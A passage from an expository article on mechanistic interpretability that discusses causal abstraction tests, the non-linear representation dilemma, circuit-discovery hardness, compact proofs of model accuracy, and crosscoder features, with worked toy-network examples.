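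Vaintrob compares these statistics to temperature and pressure. The statistics describe a text as a whole, and nobody could tell from them which words are offensive or what the model classifies as an insult. The paper says they are probably best suited to coarse tasks such as detecting toxicity or the subject of a text.

Vaintrob also suggests an explanation based on curvature, but says he is somewhat unsure how the experiment worked. Training a model to avoid toxic output may resemble memorising many special cases, which would make its function curve more sharply around some texts than others. But this explanation assumes that the test texts confused the model, and most were ordinary comments and documents. Four of the seven statistics also don't measure boundaries, so the success of all seven together is little evidence about curvature.

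### A few switches in GPT-2

Another way to make patterns manageable is to look at only a few units. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) does this for the last layer of GPT-2 small, choosing eight of its 3,072 hidden units. These are the units whose states differed most between words that the layer processes almost linearly and words that it processes slightly less linearly. Eight units allow only 256 on/off patterns, and some of these sort words by grammar. A pattern with one particular unit on is typical of "the", "and" and "is". If a second unit is also on, the word is often a subject pronoun such as "he" or "she".

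Balogh also found seven units that are usually on and another that tends to come on when they are off. Removing the layer's MLP raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by 10 percent when all seven were on and by 43 percent when all seven were off. An untrained copy of the model showed no such arrangement, so the model seems to have learned it.

The evidence that on/off states are enough is weaker. Balogh reports that on/off states predict which words need the most nonlinear processing with 79.2 percent accuracy, compared with 78.8 percent for the units' exact outputs. But only a quarter of the words are in this group, so always answering "no" would be right 75 percent of the time, and neither method does much better. On/off states were clearly worse at predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 22 percent of the variation compared with 36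 percent for exact outputs.

The arrangement of seven units and one exception did not appear in the larger models GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. Balogh concedes that it may arise only because the small model has so few units. Balogh also inferred the meanings of the patterns by inspecting the words, without an independent check.

### A group has no formula

Grouping can attach a phrase such as "decimal point" to a huge number of regions, which a region list doesn't do. But the regions in a group still have different formulas, so no single formula describes the group. In the six-unit network, the patterns 110110 and 110010 differ in one digit, so a program that groups similar patterns could well put them together, but their formulas are −x and −y. The average, −(x + y)/2, gives −3.5 at (2, 5), where the network outputs −2.

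The group supports a true generalization, that the output is negative whenever x and y are both positive, but this isn't enough to calculate the output. As with Aletheia's merged loan formulas, the readable version no longer describes the network exactly.

In this case an exact summary exists, because the output in both regions is minus the smaller of x and y. Comparing the patterns suggests that the two regions belong together, but someone still has to notice what the formulas have in common.

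## What must a better description do, and how can it be tested?

For two neighbouring regions of the six-unit network, "minus the smaller of x and y" replaces two formulas without loss. In a network with a hundred million regions, nobody can check a summary against every region. People therefore have to decide in advance what a summary must achieve, and need tests that don't require the full list.

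The failures in earlier sections suggest four requirements for an abstraction, meaning a description in fewer, higher-level variables:

- It has few enough variables for a person to keep track of them.
- It states which part of the network carries each variable. Aletheia's three loan formulas have no such link, because Sudjianto and colleagues fitted them to the borrowers' outcomes.
- It correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internal values. The seven rows for the six-unit network don't allow this, as the example of the broken unit v₁ showed.
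- It has a known error. The average of two neighbouring formulas was off by 1.5 at the input (2, 5), and nothing in the average warned of this.

A region list meets only the last requirement, with an error of zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set similar conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It has to refer to things that exist inside the network, trace the steps from cause to effect, and make predictions that could be false. They note that sorting a network's inputs or internal vectors into clusters gives a simpler account of its behaviour and testable predictions, but doesn't trace any causes. Grouping regions doesn't trace causes either.

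### Swapping a value between two inputs

Geiger and colleagues developed a way to test the link between an abstraction and a network, building on definitions by Beckers and Halpern. In this approach, called causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and says where each of its variables is located in the network. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree.

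The earlier example of a network that finds the largest of three positive numbers shows how this works. Suppose its first layer computes

- u₁ = ReLU(a)
- u₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- u₃ = ReLU(c)

and its second layer computes

- v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂)
- v₂ = ReLU(u₃ − u₁ − u₂)

with the output v₁ + v₂. The proposed algorithm first finds M, the larger of a and b, and then returns the larger of M and c. The proposed location of M is the sum u₁ + u₂.

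For the input (2, 5, 3), M is 5 and the output is 5. For the input (4, 1, 9), M is 4. If we run the algorithm on the first input but give M its value from the second, it returns the larger of 4 and 3, which is 4. We make the same change in the network by copying u₁ = 4 and u₂ = 0 from the second input and leaving u₃ at 3. Then v₁ = 4, v₂ = 0 and the output is 4, as predicted.

A rival algorithm first finds N, the larger of b and c, and compares it with a. Suppose u₂ and u₃ encode N. Take the input (2, 5, 3) again and give N its value from (4, 7, 3), which is 7. The rival algorithm would then output 7. In the network, this change sets both u₂ and u₃ to 3 and leaves u₁ at 2, so the output is 5 and the rival algorithm fails the test.

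Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so only the internal change can distinguish them. The test needs only a few runs of the network, so it is practical even for networks with too many regions to list. The usual score is the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

### Two accounts that both pass

Passing the test does not make an explanation the only one. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Méloux and colleagues have shown that many algorithms can match the same network. A network for XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, is small enough to show how this happens. Let

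- h₁ = ReLU(x + y)
- h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On one account, the network counts the ones (h₁), checks whether both inputs are 1 (h₂), and subtracts twice the second result from the first. On another, it checks whether at least one input is 1 (h₁ − h₂) and whether both are (h₂), then subtracts the second result from the first. Both accounts pass every test that swaps their own variables, because they are two ways of writing the same formula, h₁ − 2h₂.

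But the two accounts disagree about what would happen if the variable for "both are 1" changed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose both inputs are 1 and we set that variable to 0. On the counting account, the count stays at 2, so the output becomes 2. On the other account, "at least one" stays at 1, so h₁ has to fall to 1 and the output becomes 1. The network's behaviour supports both answers about what the check contributes.

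It is reasonable here to prefer the counting account because each of its variables is a single unit, but the same rule could exclude good explanations of larger networks, where many units respond to several unrelated things. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that analysed networks trained on the same algebraic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both explanations looked valid.

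### A mapping that does all the work

The trouble gets worse if an explanation may link its variables to the network in any way. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three views of where a network stores a variable: in particular units, in directions, or in some arbitrary nonlinear arrangement of a layer's values. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if arbitrary arrangements are allowed, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs that task.

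One assumption is that each layer's values still identify the input uniquely. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from those values, compute any variable the algorithm needs, and find new values that make the network produce the required answer. Because the mapping itself contains the algorithm, we learn almost nothing about the network from the match. The mapping can in effect be an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

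The network for the largest of three numbers does not satisfy this assumption. The inputs (5, 2, 1) and (5, 3, 1) both produce first-layer outputs of 5, 0 and 1, but the larger of b and c is 2 in one case and 3 in the other. No mapping, however complicated, can recover that number from the first-layer outputs, so the rival algorithm is wrong about this network. It can't be ruled out this way in large networks that keep all the information about their inputs.

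Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer based on the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear mapping, the algorithm matched untrained models with random weights on 100 percent of swaps, although those models could not do the task.

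Linear mappings, which assume that variables are directions, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. That seems to favour linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these mappings may contribute part of the solution too.

Testing a mapping on new material helps. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on some names and tested it on others, its score dropped sharply. Nonlinear mappings also failed to match one algorithm in a simpler task of comparing pairs of inputs, although Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their mapping. Causal abstraction remains useful, provided that researchers restrict the mapping before they look for a match and count its complexity as part of the explanation's complexity.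 Otherwise they can move all the difficulty out of the algorithm and into the mapping, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

### Finding the right parts

Researchers also have to find the units that correspond to an algorithm's variables. They often start by looking for a small circuit responsible for some behaviour. Each extra unit in the network doubles the number of possible subsets, so trying them all soon becomes impossible.

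Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case. Settling for an approximate answer may not help, since Adolfi and van Rooij reported a proof in a related talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), that understanding circuits is hard even to approximate. Finding the most economical network is hard too. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of hidden units that a network with two hidden layers needs for a given task, even when the network has only one input.

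Some hardness results about circuits don't apply to ReLU networks. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, show that finding the neurons necessary for an animal's behaviour is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. But their proof relies on circuits that are extremely hard to simulate, whereas running a ReLU network takes a single pass through its layers.

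All these results are about the hardest possible cases, and a trained network may have structure that makes the search easier. They are also mostly about finding the best circuit. Testing a proposed circuit on a sample of inputs takes little computation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that current search methods typically find circuits that are only approximately the best. The results make it unlikely that one general procedure will find the best explanation of every network, but they give no reason to stop looking for good explanations.

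### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

Swapping variables tests an explanation on a sample of cases. It doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour the explanation covers, or how much work it saves compared with a complete list. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure both in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy, then compare the proof's length with the accuracy it guarantees.

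Gross and colleagues' main example is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention layer, 8,320 parameters and no ReLU units. Without ReLU units, the complete list has a row for each possible input instead of each region, which makes 64^4 rows, or about 16.8 million. They trained 151 such networks, which averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

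The networks use a simple mechanism in which attention gives more weight to larger numbers and the network copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.44. For the input 10, 12, 7, 11, the 12 therefore gets about 73 percent of the weight, the 11 gets 21 percent, the 10 gets 6 percent, and the 7 gets almost nothing. The copying step then gives 12 the highest score.

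One can prove a network's exact accuracy by treating it as a black box and running it on all 16.8 million inputs. This takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

A shorter proof uses part of the mechanism. The last number in the sequence has a special role because the network gives its answer from that position. The other numbers affect the answer only through a weighted average. In the example, the 10 and the 7 together can't do more damage than the worse of the two would do alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This reduces the computation to about 2^25 operations, or 34 million, and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per position.

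The shortest proofs also use the rule that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. They take around 2^21 operations because they don't check every combination of three numbers. Where the explanation doesn't determine what the network does, Gross and colleagues assume the worst, which lowers the guarantee to about 70 percent.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
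|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Avoid combinations of three | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Also simplify attention to one main direction | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

A guarantee of 70 percent means that the proof can't rule out a mistake on the other 30 percent of inputs, even though the complete check shows that the network almost never makes one.

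### What the explanation leaves open

The last column of the table measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. Unexplained dimensions are the numbers that someone would still have to look up after accepting the whole explanation of the network's structure.

Running the network on every input leaves the whole table of outputs unexplained. The table has 64 scores for each of 64^4 inputs, or 64^5 = 2^30 numbers, about a billion. The cubic proof replaces it with five smaller tables. Three have 64 rows and 64 columns, and two have 64 rows and 4 columns, for a total of 12,800 numbers. They record, for instance, how strongly each input number attracts attention and what the network copies when it attends to that number.

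The network has 8,320 parameters, so the cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than the network contains. This happens because the small tables are products of the network's matrices, much like a row of a region list, and a proof that uses only the products leaves out how they were computed. The proof in the last row of the table leaves about 4,000 numbers unexplained.

Knowing the structure can also improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f and g, which both depend on a quantity y. When y is 0, f is 10 and g is 0. When y is 1, f is 0 and g is 10. The sum is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0, because it uses y = 1 for f and y = 0 for g. If g depends on little besides y, one can move its average for each y into f before finding the lowest values, which gives 10 in this example. In Gross and colleagues' proofs,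 a similar method raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with a proof of about the same length.

The amount of computation saved grows quickly with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, which is 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy. Better computers will not make it feasible to run every input in such a case, so the explanation allows a guarantee that enumeration can't.

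The same measure shows that a complete region list gives no reason to treat its rows together, so each row needs its own check. Suppose someone wants to prove that the tent-map network with twenty folds always outputs a number between 0 and 1. With the region list, they have to check 1,048,576 rows. With the folding rule, they can give an equally exact proof by checking that the two pieces of a single fold keep any number between 0 and 1 in that range, then applying this result twenty times.

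### Is a short proof the same as understanding?

Gross and colleagues tested whether better explanations lead to better guarantees. Some of their proofs assume that a single direction determines how attention depends on the numbers. Across the 151 networks, the guarantees tended to be stronger where this assumption was closer to the truth, even for proofs of the same length. For one group of proofs, the accuracy of the assumption accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the guarantees.

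Across all the proofs, however, those that use more of the mechanism give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A shorter description usually loses some information, so proofs can be compared fairly only if they are of similar length.

The measure has limits as an account of understanding. A bound on accuracy doesn't identify which answers are wrong, whereas a complete list reproduces every mistake. Gross and colleagues also admit that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. They worked out the mechanism by ordinary methods, then used proofs to check it. A short proof can also be hard for a person to follow, the same difficulty that arose with compression as a standard of understanding.

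Even so, the method makes it harder to be overconfident about an explanation. The proof that relies most heavily on the explanation "it attends to the largest number and copies it" guarantees a much lower accuracy than the network actually achieves, even though that explanation sounds complete and most readers would probably accept it. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the network's matrices do the copying.

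### Small errors that might add up

The biggest obstacle is error that has no visible structure. In Gross and colleagues' explanation, one direction in the attention calculation matters and the rest is noise. This is nearly true, since the main component is about 620 times as large as the next. But the calculation multiplies several matrices, and each deviates slightly from this description in its own way.

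In the actual network, these deviations largely cancel, but we can't simply assume this in a proof. If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.3, but if they all have the same sign, it is 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

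To do better, someone has to show that the errors cancel. Multiplying out the matrices would check this, but it brings back the work the explanation was meant to save. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, requiring strict proof may be too demanding even when an explanation is good. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. People already use explanations this way elsewhere. For example, they don't prove that the molecules in a room won't all gather in one corner. However, such estimates would give up the certainty that a region list provides.

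### A ReLU layer as a sum of rectangles

The proofs about the largest number involve no ReLU units. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to a layer of 512 ReLU units. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and returns the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Earlier researchers had found that networks of this kind turn each number into a point on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. The network then averages the two points. Unless the points are opposite each other, their average lies at half the sum of the two angles or in the opposite direction. The ReLU layer has to double this angle to recover the sum. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every input, but this check doesn't explain how the units do it.

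Yip and colleagues found that each unit has its own angle, φ. If the averaged point is at angle s, the unit's output is proportional to ReLU(cos(s + φ)). Its effect on the score of a possible answer is proportional to cos(t + 2φ), where t is that answer's angle. The important discovery is that the angle in a unit's outgoing weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its incoming weights, which is why the second formula contains 2φ.

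The layer adds up these products over all its units. One can picture each unit as a thin rectangle whose height is the product and whose width depends on the size of the unit's weights. Together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, and that area has a simple formula:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − t)

where φ runs once around the circle. The result is largest when t equals 2s, the doubled angle, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

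This doesn't take many units. With s and t both zero, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced units of equal width give 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693. The real network uses several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each, and has on the order of a hundred units per circle. The units are unevenly spaced, but the layer's error is only 3 to 5 percent.

According to the formula for one hidden layer, 512 units that read 128 numbers can have more than 10^123 regions. At most 3,481 of them contain a pair of numbers to be added. The explanation in terms of area doesn't require listing any of these regions. As the angle s changes, units switch off on one side of the circle and others switch on at the opposite side, so the activation pattern keeps changing while the formula for the sum stays the same. The boundaries matter so little because each is only where a rectangle's height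 reaches zero.

Yip and colleagues bounded the error without running the network on every pair. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the width and position of each rectangle limit how far its area can be from the true area. Computing the bound takes a number of steps proportional to the number of units, and the bound holds for all pairs at once.

The guaranteed error is 48 to 70 percent, depending on the circle, far more than the actual 3 to 5 percent. Still, a bound below 100 percent shows that the formula captures part of what the layer does for every input. The gap again arises because the rectangles overestimate the area where they are too crowded and underestimate it where they are too sparse. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues, who write that "we don't completely understand numerical integration", have no quick way to calculate by how much.

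They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights matched the same circle, as the explanation requires. Within those 100 networks, the actual error was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the circles. The explanation therefore fits many, but not all, networks trained on this task.

Checking the explanation against the network's scores also showed that it was incomplete. When two points are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre, which leaves the layer little signal to use. The scores should be weak in these cases, but they weren't. The area formula with this weakness included explained 86 percent of the variation in the scores, while a formula without it explained 98 percent. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, smaller signal in most units, at twice the original frequency, which helps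 where the main signal fails. A testable explanation should allow this kind of correction, in which a specific wrong prediction leads researchers to a specific missing part.

### Proofs from learned features

People had to work out these explanations by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program might produce them instead. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the values in many layers of a model using one shared set of features. It uses only a few features for each input, which gives a shorter description of what is happening in the model.

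In principle, one can turn this description into a proof layer by layer. At each layer, one needs to know how far the crosscoder's values are from the model's real values. This error combines the previous layer's error, which the current layer may enlarge, with a new error that the current layer introduces. If every layer can triple the existing error and adds 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4 after four. Real models have many more layers, so the bound can quickly become too large to be useful.

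Much of the new error arises because features interact. If only one feature affects a ReLU unit, we can work out that feature's effect separately. But when two features affect the unit, it may switch on for the combination even though it stays off for either alone, like the "wheels and windows" unit in the earlier car example. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of the total input to a typical unit.

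The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. This raised the share to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 80 percent increased the error in reproducing the model's values by 20 percent. In one test, they kept only the strongest feature at each unit in a layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full crosscoder description retained, compared with 10 percent without the penalty.

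Unlike OpenBox's training rule, which changes the model, the penalty changes only the description. The description is still far from exact. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The error bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but too loose to guarantee anything for the whole model. The description also got much worse in later layers.

A more modest use of the numbers seems achievable sooner. Even when they are too large for a proof, they show which features interact, and the researchers used them to find groups of features with related meanings.

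### Which kind of simplicity?

When several explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that simplicity can mean different things. One can count the things an explanation mentions, or measure the length of its text or of the shortest program that could generate it.

How simple a region list is depends heavily on the measure used. The character classifier's list is enormous by the first two measures. By the third, it is about as simple as the network itself, because a program can regenerate it from the weights. The third measure therefore can't explain why the list is so unhelpful.

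Another of their proposed measures has a similar limitation. It scores explanations by how much better they predict many observations together than one by one. An exact description predicts each output with certainty, so it can't do any better on all of them together. The tent map's million rows and the folding rule therefore both score zero, although only the rule connects the rows.

Compact proofs measure how much computation it takes to establish a fact about the network. This addresses the complaint about region lists more directly, since a program that generates a hundred million rows still has to go through them. It can also help us choose between competing explanations, because the better one should give a stronger guarantee for the same amount of work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which a more detailed explanation of networks trained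 on an algebraic task did this.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, and usually requires a real mechanism. Jaburi helped with one of Gross and colleagues' proofs, so their assessment isn't entirely independent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models. Gross and colleagues' guarantees cover whole networks, but those networks have only around ten thousand parameters. Yip and colleagues' bounds cover one layer of a network that adds two numbers, and the crosscoder bounds cover single layers of a model that is tiny by current standards.
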